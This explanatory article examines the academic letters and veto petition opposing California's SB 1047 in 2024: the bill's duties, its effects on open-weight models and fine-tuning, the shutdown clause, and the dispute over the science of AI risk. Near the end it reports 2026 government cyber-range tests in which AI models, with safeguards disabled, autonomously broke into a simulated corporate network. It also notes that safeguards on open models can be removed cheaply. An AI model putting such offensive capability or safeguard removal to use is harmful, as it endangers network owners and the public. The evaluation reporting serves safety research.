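# University of California faculty and student letters opposing SB 1047

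## What was SB 1047, and who signed the letters against it?

In early August 2024, AI researchers at seven campuses of the University of California (UC) signed a statement against Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), a California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. Staff and alumni of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) also wrote a letter against it. In September, after the state legislature had passed the bill, three UC Berkeley professors were the first signatories of an open letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. That letter had many more signatories, mostly from industry. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

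Most of the organised opposition to SB 1047 came from trade associations, investors and AI companies. The letters stood out because they came from university researchers, who had their own concern that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models that academics study but cannot afford to build. Some prominent academics supported the bill, including one at Berkeley. The main accounts of the UC statement come from groups that campaigned against the bill, and they omit some basic facts, including who organised the statement.

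### The bill in early August 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, on 7 February 2024. The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice co-sponsored it, which in California means they promoted it from outside the legislature. In its bill analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarized the opposition at that stage as the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, and a coalition of industry associations. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. By the time of the UC statement, it had reached the Assembly Appropriations Committee's suspense file, where costly bills wait until the committee decides on them all together.

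The duties applied to *covered models*, which were those whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. One high-end AI chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so such a run would keep ten thousand chips busy for about four months. A company's location made no difference if it did business in California. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee relied on the cost threshold when it told legislators that the bill's requirements were "not onerous".

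Under the bill, the developer of a covered model had to guard against *critical harm*. The definition included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that cause mass casualties. It also included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes that a model carries out autonomously, if either causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

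The bill required the developer to write a safety and security protocol, setting out its tests and safeguards, before training began. Before release, the developer had to assess the model's risks and provide "reasonable assurance" that it would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to a Brookings analysis, the bill stated that this did not mean full certainty. Developers would largely have assessed themselves. As TIME noted, the bill set up no licensing regime and did not require an agency to approve training runs in advance. The state Attorney General could act against a developer whose irresponsible behaviour caused severe harm or whose negligence threatened public safety, according to a press release from Wiener's office. The bill also gave legal protection to employees who reported safety problems.

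The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), a business lobby that led a coalition against the bill, described the same text much more harshly. It wrote that a developer had to make a "positive safety determination" before training could start and faced criminal penalties for breaking the rules. It read the bill as holding the developer responsible for failing to foresee any conceivable misuse, even by an outsider who had broken through the model's safeguards. Operators of large computing clusters also had to predict whether a prospective customer meant to deploy a covered model and have the means to shut the model down.

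The academics' main complaint concerned the release of *open-weight* models, more loosely called open source. A model's weights, or parameters, are the very large set of numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, as Meta did with its Llama models, so that anyone can download the model, run it, inspect it and change it. The usual way to change a model is *fine-tuning*, a much shorter round of further training on new examples, which usually costs a small fraction of the original training. Fine-tuning might teach a general model medical vocabulary or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. The bill counted copies and modified versions of a covered model as *derivatives* and extended its rules to them.

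This mattered for the requirement that a developer be able to carry out a *full shutdown*, or stop a covered model from running. Critics called it a kill switch. A company that has published its weights cannot shut down the copies other people have downloaded, so on a literal reading no developer could both publish weights and comply. Wiener had already narrowed the requirement. TIME reported on 7 August that the current text exempted the original developer once a model had left its control, and in effect treated heavily modified versions as new models. The sponsors later gave a figure for "heavily modified" in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the bill's critics in Congress: if another developer spent more than $10 million fine-tuning an open model, responsibility for its safety passed to that developer.

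The early August text would also have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology, and CalCompute, a public cloud-computing cluster where startups, researchers and community groups could work with large models. The university had a possible stake in CalCompute, since Wiener had committed to working with the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on placing the cluster within California's university system. Amendments in mid-August dropped the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with the ordinary legal standard of reasonable care. The UC researchers had therefore signed against a stricter text than the one Newsom vetoed.

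### The University of California statement

CalChamber summarised the statement on 9 August 2024 in a roundup of that week's opposition. The other items were a *Fortune* commentary by Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and a letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee. The UC signers were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at seven of the university's ten campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. Postdocs and graduate students from the University of Southern California and Stanford also signed, but CalChamber mentioned no faculty from either.

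The signers called their perspective "researcher-centric". They objected that the bill would have a chilling effect on the release of open models and that its near-term exemptions for open-weight models were inadequate. They also doubted that forecasts of AI risk or assessments of model capabilities had a scientific basis. They expected the bill to damage the economy while offering what they called "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits".

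CalChamber did not report the day of the statement, who organised it, whom it addressed or how many people signed it. CalChamber's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) repeated the description on 21 August and directed readers to the full text, but again named no signers.

Context Fund, an organisation from the startup world that also opposed the bill, keeps a running collection of criticism called *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*. The collection lists an open letter titled "Academic Researcher Concerns Re: SB-1047". In the passage quoted there, the writers speak as students and faculty of the University of California and call the bill "fundamentally wrongheaded". Context Fund counts 70 signatures: 43 from California academics, 21 from academics elsewhere and 6 from people in industry.

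This is probably the statement that CalChamber summarised. The wording is similar, with questionable and unscientific benefits in one excerpt and "questionably real problems" and "scientifically unfounded methods" in the other. But the excerpts have no sentence in common, and the chamber's summary lists nobody from outside California, although almost a third of the 70 signatories are from elsewhere. Those signatories may have added their names after 9 August, since Context Fund was still updating its page after 16 August, when Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, came out against the bill. There may also have been a second UC letter, but neither organisation mentions two.

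Neither account attributes a position on SB 1047 to the university itself. The signers spoke for themselves and gave their campus as an affiliation, which is easy to miss in a list of opponents where "seven University of California campuses" appears next to business coalitions and members of Congress. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, opposed the bill from May 2024 onwards. It lists UC Berkeley among its founding members and collaborators, but that does not amount to a Berkeley position on the bill.

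Not everyone with a UC affiliation agreed. UC Law San Francisco's *Unpacking California's AI Safety Legislation* (2024), a notice to reporters dated 4 September, offered law professors who could explain the bill's risks and benefits. One of them, Robin Feldman, appreciated the impulse to legislate and was optimistic that regulators would consider national security and economic strength when applying the law.

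Lobbying letters soon cited the academics' opposition. On 27 August, eight organisations, including the Chamber of Progress, the trade group NetChoice and Context Fund, asked Newsom to veto the bill. Their letter, published by R Street Institute as *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), said that academics from world-leading universities opposed it. The only source for that claim, given in a footnote, was a page by Context Fund, one of the signatories. The coalition also complained that CalCompute had by then shrunk to a feasibility study, which would have mattered more to university researchers than to most of the companies involved.

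### The Caltech letter and the veto petition

Caltech is a private university outside the UC system. Context Fund gives the title of its letter as "Caltech Personnel and Alumni: Opposition to SB 1047", and quotes the signers' complaint that burdensome and unrealistic rules would threaten their ability to advance research. "Personnel and alumni" could include administrators and graduates who had long since left for industry, and there is no tally of how many of either signed. According to Brookings, the bill still required "reasonable assurance" when the letter came out, so the letter predates the mid-August amendments.

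The veto petition is far better documented, because its organisers published every name. *Open Letter*, headed "Please Veto Senate Bill 1047", lists 228 signatories. The page's last-updated date is 16 September 2023, five months before Wiener introduced the bill, so the year must be a mistake for 2024. The first three names are Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, all professors at UC Berkeley. The fourth is a company's chief executive, and the rest are mostly founders, executives, engineers and investors.

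Only eight of the 228 entries list a UC affiliation. Besides the three at the top, these are two more faculty members, William Wang of Santa Barbara and Xin Eric Wang of Santa Cruz, and three doctoral students: Romil Bhardwaj of Berkeley, Michael Saxon of Santa Barbara and Luke McDermott of San Diego. About 21 entries, or 9 percent, list any university. The software company Kindo has nine entries, one more than UC.

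Those nine entries come from six people, since three of Kindo's staff appear twice. Mike Maples, a venture capitalist, also appears twice, so there are at most 224 distinct signers. Anyone could sign through a form on the page, and some entries give only a first name and a job title. Although academics are listed first on *Open Letter*, it would be a mistake to describe it as a letter from Berkeley or from academics.

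The petition barely mentions universities. It praises California's academic research in its opening lines, then turns to open-source development, investment and small business. Some signers made the academic case in messages to Newsom. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would kill open-source models, which research needs, including research on AI safety. William Wang worried that it would pull resources away from core academic programs at UC campuses and so harm faculty and students. The petition and messages don't show who wrote the August statement. Some of these eight people may have signed it or helped to organise it, but the two published accounts of it contain no names to check against the petition.

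### What the signatures can show about academic opinion

The bill's sponsors counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters. Excluding six people from industry, Context Fund's tally for the UC letter is 64. The petition adds at most 21 more, since an unknown number of people signed both. The two sides therefore had about the same number of signers. This is little evidence of what the thousands of researchers who signed nothing thought, because nobody recorded how many people received each letter and declined, and signers tend to be people who feel strongly or know the organisers.

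UC Berkeley faculty disagreed about the bill. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, publicly backed it in the same week as the UC statement. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) described it as the bare minimum for effective regulation. In remarks collected by Context Fund, Ben Recht, also a Berkeley computer scientist, saw no need for the bill and expected it to strengthen whoever already had the most resources. Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia wanted it vetoed. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that a second group of academics, including the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, endorsed the bill in early September.

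The supporters' list has the more famous names. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both hold the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, while an unknown share of the UC signers were graduate students and postdocs. How much that should count depends on the claim. A long career at the front of the field adds some weight to a view on catastrophic risk from future models, although Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Bengio and Hinton, signed the veto petition. A doctoral student probably knows as well as a Turing laureate which models a university laboratory uses and what it would lose if companies stopped publishing them.

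Some of the academics also had business interests that may not be apparent from their university titles. LeCun signed the petition as a professor at New York University but was also chief AI scientist at Meta, whose open models came up most often in the debate. Li, whose commentary appeared in the same week as the UC statement, had founded World Labs, a startup that had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Supporters of the bill had ties to industry too. Hinton, formerly of Google Brain, and the head of legal at Elon Musk's company xAI both signed a public letter for the bill on 9 September, Axios reported. Jan Alberts, who signed the veto petition, alleged that supporters had set up companies to profit from the bill, but did not name any. Most of the people who signed the UC statement were not named in the accounts that publicised it, so it is unclear whether they had business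 interests.

A survey with a proper sample would be better evidence than any of these lists. Wiener's side cited one in another California Senate press release, which reported that 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety to have a higher priority in AI research and that 73 percent had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. But those questions were about AI in general, so a researcher could hold both views and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

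## Would the bill have restricted academic research or open models?

The signers' main argument was that university labs would lose access to the weights of the most capable models even if the law placed no duty on them. A $100 million training run is far beyond a university lab's budget, so academics study these models either by querying a company's servers or by downloading weights that a company has published. With the weights, they can trace what happens inside a model, retrain it, or repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same system. A company that publishes weights usually charges nothing for them and cannot take them back if someone misuses them. If a law then adds a risk of liability for that misuse, the company can avoid the risk with little lost revenue by keeping its next model private. CalChamber summarized the UC signers' version of the argument in one line about chilling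 effects on open releases "to the detriment of research".

Fei-Fei Li argued much the same in *Fortune* on 6 August. She wrote, in passages that CalChamber reproduced, that limits on open development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, and asked how universities would train students who had no access to the proper models. She also expected people to hesitate to build on programs that someone might later delete. On the veto petition, the *Open Letter*, Gonzalez went further, predicting that the bill would "kill" open-source development. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, was closer to the UC signers and asked Newsom not to make people "scared to develop and release open source models".

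In a letter that R Street published, a coalition made a more careful and defensible claim than Gonzalez's. It accepted that the bill banned no existing open model, but expected open models near the frontier to be phased out gradually. This would hurt safety research and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the computing threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had used. Labs could therefore have kept using every open model they already had, and the loss would have come later, as those models fell behind.

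### How the text changed in August

The UC signers were probably responding to the 3 July version. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists two further amended versions, dated 19 and 22 August, before the final one. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, summarised the main changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Five of those changes are relevant to the academics' case.

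| Provision | July text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training, "a covered model" and any derivatives it controls | Same, but only for covered models it controls |
| Fine-tuning that creates a new covered model | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost above $10 million |
| Standard | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
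| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Statement of compliance, under existing law on false documents |
| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |

The perjury clause drew more attention than it deserved. Perjury in California requires a person to state something they know to be false, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) pointed out. An honest mistake in a safety assessment would therefore not have qualified, although some critics claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee a misuse. The signer would have been a company's chief technology officer or someone more senior.

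### Duties on a university lab

A lab that trained its own model for $500,000 would have owed no safety protocol, audit or shutdown capability, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2027 a regulator could have changed the bill's computing threshold, but only the legislature could have lowered the $100 million threshold. The rules for computing clusters would not have applied to the lab either, because they covered only clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 high-end chips.

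The bill might also not have applied to UC labs, because UC is a public university. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined the "person" who could be a developer as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. Caltech and Stanford, which are private, would have met that definition.

Suppose a lab downloads an open covered model and spends $200,000 fine-tuning it. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, then $200,000 buys 2 × 10²³, or 1/150 of the fine-tuning threshold, so the lab would not have counted as a developer under either version. Calvin added that only a person's own fine-tuning counted, so a lab that started from someone else's modified model would not have had to include the earlier fine-tuning in its own total.

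Supporters were right that the bill put no direct duties on ordinary academic work. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Zoe Lofgren, Senator Wiener stressed that the $100 million threshold excluded the vast majority of developers. Brookings thought the claim that the bill applied directly to academics and small businesses was potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it. One of its examples was Li's warning that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models.

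William Wang's worry about resources for UC's academic programs is also hard to reconcile with the bill's text, since no clause took money from the university. The closest provisions were those for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, which the August amendments aimed to place within the UC system if possible. They would have taken effect only if the legislature funded them, and a working cluster would have given academics more computing power. Mozilla (2024), EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which all work on open AI, praised CalCompute in a letter that otherwise raised concerns about open source.

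### The "near-term carve outs"

The signers found the "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient, but CalChamber did not report which clauses they meant. The most likely candidates are the computing thresholds, because the June amendments fixed them only until 1 January 2027, after which the proposed Frontier Model Division could reset them. The $100 million minimum still applied to new models, but the July definition, as the law firm Orrick (2024) described it, set no minimum cost for fine-tuned ones. So a regulator could in principle have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until a lab with a $200,000 project counted as a developer under the bill.

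An agency was unlikely to set a threshold low enough to restrict academic research or open models, since any new threshold had to reflect the scientific literature and identify the models with the greatest risk. But the bill did leave that possible until the August amendments, which barred agencies from lowering the $10 million minimum.

The signers may have meant more broadly that open models fell outside the bill only because none was yet large enough, and that this would change. The August amendments did not address this concern. After the bill passed, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) criticized the lack of any legal requirement for the new board overseeing the computing thresholds to update them as AI proved safe. This criticism was only partly fair, because the final text required yearly updates to keep up with the science, and the nine-member board had one seat for the open-source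 community and two for academics. Still, an update could have lowered a threshold as easily as raised it. Because the dollar minimums were fixed, a lower threshold would have affected academics only through the companies whose models they used.

### Who answered for a modified model

A lab that spent $200,000 fine-tuning a model would have had no duties under the bill, but the company that published the original model would have. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explained that the July text treated a model with fine-tuning below the threshold as a derivative of the original. The original developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause critical harm. Before publishing, the company would therefore have had to consider how the lab or anyone else might modify the model.

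The Assembly committee had already noticed the difficulty in June. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible for a model even after fine-tuning that used almost a third as much computing as the original training, and the committee wrote that "It is not clear that this is possible." Leaked specifications, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of that amount. The committee's answer was to let the regulator revise the thresholds later.

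The final text is confusing on this point. It defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy whose fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the lab's $200,000 version is neither a covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, also read the clause as requiring more than $10 million. This looks like a drafting error, because it would make companies responsible for other people's expensive modifications but not their cheap ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* treated all fine-tuned copies below the computing threshold as derivatives. A court might well have agreed with him, since the bill instructed courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes.

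The slip would probably not have helped the company much, because the company owed the same care over its original model, which could "materially enable" a harm that somebody else completed. The company's tests also had to address later modifications, including the removal of safeguards.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, supporters argued that the bill protected open source because responsibility passed to another developer once that developer spent $10 million on fine-tuning. But the text also required 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost $30 million if 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million. The original developer would therefore have remained responsible if someone else spent $15 million on fine-tuning. Most academic fine-tuning costs far less than either threshold, so academic labs would have been spared, but the original developer would have had a reason not to publish its model. It could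 not have passed the liability on through a licence either. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archive copy of the bill, includes a clause that voids any contract shifting liability to users in exchange for access.

The August amendments made explicit that a model's developer would be liable only for harms the model had caused or materially enabled. Calvin explained that the original developer would not be liable if a malicious user could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily. A lab that teaches a model medical vocabulary poses no realistic risk of mass casualties. The developer would worry more about strangers who download the same weights and remove the safeguards. Brookings noted that people could do this to current open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

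### The shutdown requirement

Li's complaint about a "kill switch" had a better basis in the text than supporters acknowledged. An earlier definition, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, covered only computers in the custody, control or possession of the original developer or a cluster operator. In May, Wiener told developers in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that the duty ended once they had open-sourced a model. The Assembly committee rewrote the definition in June to simplify it. The new version listed the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all derivatives "controlled by a developer", and it applied the control limit only to the derivatives.

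The committee clearly did not intend the provision to apply to published models. It wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would contain no immutable kill switch. The bill also counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the provision arguably did not apply to a downloaded copy outside the developer's control. But a cautious company lawyer could have read "a covered model" to include one that the company had already published. Brookings, which criticized the bill's critics severely on other points, left open whether Li had misrepresented this provision.

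On 11 August Wiener nonetheless told Lofgren that the bill was "clear" on the point. The final amendments made it clear by limiting the duty to covered models "controlled by a developer".

Li's fear of deletion also had a small basis in the bill. The June text allowed a court to order the deletion of a covered model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat. But an order against the developer would not have erased copies on a university's own machines, and the August amendments removed the explicit mention of deletion as a remedy.

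### Whether to publish a $150 million model

A company that spent $150 million on computing to train a model, using more than 10²⁶ operations, would have been subject to most of the bill's requirements whether or not it published the weights. It would have needed a safety protocol and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have published the weights or sold access to the model.

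What counts as reasonable may differ between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for other people's copies. If its tests find no dangerous ability, it could lawfully publish. If they find that the model would give real help to someone building a biological weapon, filtered access might still be reasonable, but publication probably would not be, and the bill was meant to stop such a release. The chilling effect concerns models whose test results are inconclusive, because the company cannot predict how a court would judge its decision.

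Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" did not remove that uncertainty. On 23 August an industry coalition, in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024), asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if a developer "cannot totally eliminate" the chance that a third party would use it for harm. It almost certainly could, since the bill prohibited only unreasonable risk. The bill also required courts to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, warned in a message on the petition that companies would protect themselves by doing what everyone else did. If most developers kept their weights private, the comparison could count against a company that published its own.

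A first violation could have cost this company up to $15 million, or 10 percent of its computing bill, and a later one up to $45 million, plus damages. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the attorney general could seek civil penalties only once harm had happened or was imminent, but a single injury or damage to property would have been enough. Brookings overstated this limit when it wrote that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm had happened or was imminent. The attorney general could also seek an injunction without showing that harm had occurred, though Calvin noted that California courts grant one only against a threat of irreparable injury. In a strong enough case, the state could have tried to block a release in advance.

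Brookings gave the best reply to the chilling-effect argument. It acknowledged that the bill would make open release harder if a jury thought releasing a dangerous model without restrictions was unreasonable, but added that this matters only where ordinary negligence law does not already impose a similar standard. This reduces the likely effect but doesn't eliminate it. An injured person who sues under ordinary law has to find out what the company knew, whereas the bill would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol and audit reports, and sue over violations.

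### The objections that remained

None of these replies was to the UC signers. Wiener was answering Lofgren, and *Setting the Record Straight* responded to House Democrats. Brookings discussed Li and the Caltech letter, whose signers had called the required degree of confidence "virtually impossible". The supporting letter by Bengio and colleagues, which Lessig also signed, addressed the general charge that the bill would hamper innovation. As TIME reported, they replied that the bill applied only to the largest models, that big developers had already promised many of the same measures, and that rules in Europe and China were stricter. Even if all of that is true, a company might still decide to keep its weights private.

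By the time the bill passed, the amendments had resolved the concerns about shutting down published models and about a regulator turning small fine-tuning projects into covered models, but not the objection about releases. On 19 August, after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats told the Assembly speaker that the bill would still push developers towards closed models. Lofgren's earlier letter, which the committee's Democrats also published, cited a July report in which a federal agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them yet.

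We can only guess how many models companies would have held back. On the petition, Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, predicted that large organisations would find open weights "far too risky", but he was forecasting other people's decisions. Companies could also have shared weights privately with selected labs. Foley & Lardner noted that the July restrictions did not mention private or not-for-profit use, and the final text still focused on commercial and public release, though it added "foreseeably public" use. Private sharing would have helped well-connected groups at Berkeley or Stanford more than a graduate student elsewhere who wanted to download a model.

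## Was the science of AI risk too weak to support the bill?

The UC signers doubted that the bill would prevent a mass-casualty attack, a benefit that might have justified losing some open models. They objected to the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment", a phrase that CalChamber quoted without the reasoning behind it. In AI testing, a capability is something a model can do, such as finding a security flaw in a program, whether or not anyone has used it to cause harm.

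The objection combines three claims: nobody had shown that catastrophic risks from AI were real, tests could not reliably reveal whether a model had dangerous abilities, and a law should not depend on such tests. A person can hold one without the others. For example, someone might think a catastrophe unlikely but still want companies to check for the risk, or fear one but think the available tests too crude to base a law on.

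### Lofgren's letters

In a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024, which House Science Committee Democrats published, Zoe Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were badly underdeveloped. Developers could not yet use any standardized evaluation to determine with confidence that a model could cause a critical harm. On her reading, the bill nonetheless required firms to follow voluntary guidance from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and based their liability on it, even though that guidance did not yet exist.

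Lofgren also saw little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She cited a paper on open models by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. Her description was fair in August 2024, but supporters could accept it because the dispute was about what future models would be able to do. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Wiener had conceded in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, that no current model had the hazardous capabilities, that the next generation probably wouldn't either, and that perhaps no model ever would.

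Lofgren raised the subject again on 19 August with Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that the amendments had improved the bill but that it still lacked an "evidentiary basis". As an example of disagreement within the field, they cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, and said it had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities", which are abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow.

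The paper supports their case less than they suggested. It argued that many sudden jumps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a sum rises steadily from 50 to 90 percent, its accuracy on complete five-digit answers leaps from 3 to 59 percent. On this account, the abilities are still real and should be easier to forecast than people had thought.

Lofgren and Eshoo called the benefits doubtful for a separate reason. They preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, and pointed out that a model published in another state would reach California through the internet. Given the bill's reach, the objection about out-of-state models applies mainly to developers that do no business in California.

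### The supporters' replies

Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell wrote to the state's leaders on the same day as Lofgren's first letter, in reply to investors who had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The four accepted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but called them "probable and significant enough" to make safety testing necessary and thought that some could emerge within years rather than decades. They gave no figure for the probability and cited no study. They relied instead on their standing as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", which is unlikely to persuade a critic who thinks nobody can forecast these risks well.

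They also argued that if the risks were fictional, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But a company would have to pay for tests, audits and lawyers even if no catastrophe happened.

In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener also cited press reports that models were fast approaching a dangerous level of skill with biological weapons, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Most of this evidence was expert opinion about the near future. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice claimed that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. Gandhi's other example was a study that turned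 GPT-4 into a system with "rudimentary" web-hacking skills, far below what a $500 million attack on critical infrastructure would require.

Lofgren was right that the standards were unfinished. Wiener acknowledged that NIST had issued only a detailed draft of its guidance on preventing misuse, but he expected the rules to improve with the field because the bill referred to NIST and industry practice. If legislators waited for complete clarity, he wrote, they would never pass anything. Gandhi denied that the bill made NIST's guidance compulsory.

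Wiener replied that the bill would require the largest labs to do the testing they had already promised the White House and, later, an international summit in Seoul. In May he had written that their existing tests would substantially meet the bill's requirements. He thought a legal duty would improve on the promises because competition would otherwise tempt companies to cut corners. Employees of leading AI companies agreed in September that testing for severe harms was "feasible and appropriate", Axios reported.

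These replies show that companies could run tests, but not that the tests worked. A company can faithfully test every model and still miss a dangerous ability. If the signers' complaint about capability assessment was that tests can miss such abilities, the supporters did not answer it.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

In 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led, in its analysis of a later AI bill. According to the report, measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk.

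Whether the bill was worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the harm it might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that it cost $100 million a year in compliance and lost research. To break even by preventing a $500 million cyberattack, it would have to lower the yearly chance of one by 20 percentage points. For a pandemic costing $1 trillion, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. Nobody in 2024 could estimate the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that precisely, so the signers had good reason to distrust the forecasts. But opponents of the bill could not show that its effect would be smaller than 0.01 points either.

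People who wanted to wait had to assume that a clear warning would come before the first disaster and that legislators would then act quickly. They also had to accept that some mistakes would be permanent, since a company cannot recall published model weights. People who wanted to act now had to assume that the required tests and safeguards would reduce the risk and hinder research only modestly.

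Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* framed the choice more starkly. It noted that Dan Hendrycks, who headed one of the bill's sponsors, put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk at 80 percent. It said large models obviously needed strict regulation if they were that dangerous, but the bill looked like overkill if they posed no existential risk. But the bill's critical harms fell far short of human extinction, so a person could think extinction very unlikely and still support the bill.

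Five days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and 15 other academics set out a more developed version of the sceptical position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. The group included Fei-Fei Li and two Berkeley professors, Dawn Song and Ion Stoica. Stoica was the first signatory of the veto petition. They argued that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and they wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines make possible. Wiener had said in May that the bill focused on marginal risk too. The group also saw no solid evidence behind the computing thresholds in President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, which were of the same kind as SB 1047's.

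But Bommasani and colleagues also thought that much more powerful and risky models were likely soon. They proposed an early-warning system that combined laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities with reports of real misuse, and a blueprint, agreed in advance, for responding to each kind of warning. This proposal depends on the capability tests working. If such tests are unscientific, as the UC signers suggested, that weakens the case for the bill, but it also weakens the case for waiting, because the tests may not give a warning in time.

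### What models could do by December 2026

Later tests have answered part of the argument about capabilities. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research organisation, published results from a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that testers can let a model attack freely. AISI built the network, called Zero Energy, to resemble a company's. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes how the network's designers modelled the likely threats and reviewed its security. They planted no deliberate way in, so a model had to find and exploit a route by itself.

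AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra. A model with a 75 percent success rate would have only about a 3 percent chance of succeeding in all 12.

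The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result is still far beyond the rudimentary hacking that Gandhi cited in 2024. Evidence about weapons has also grown, according to a state working group quoted in a 2025 California Senate press release from Wiener's office.

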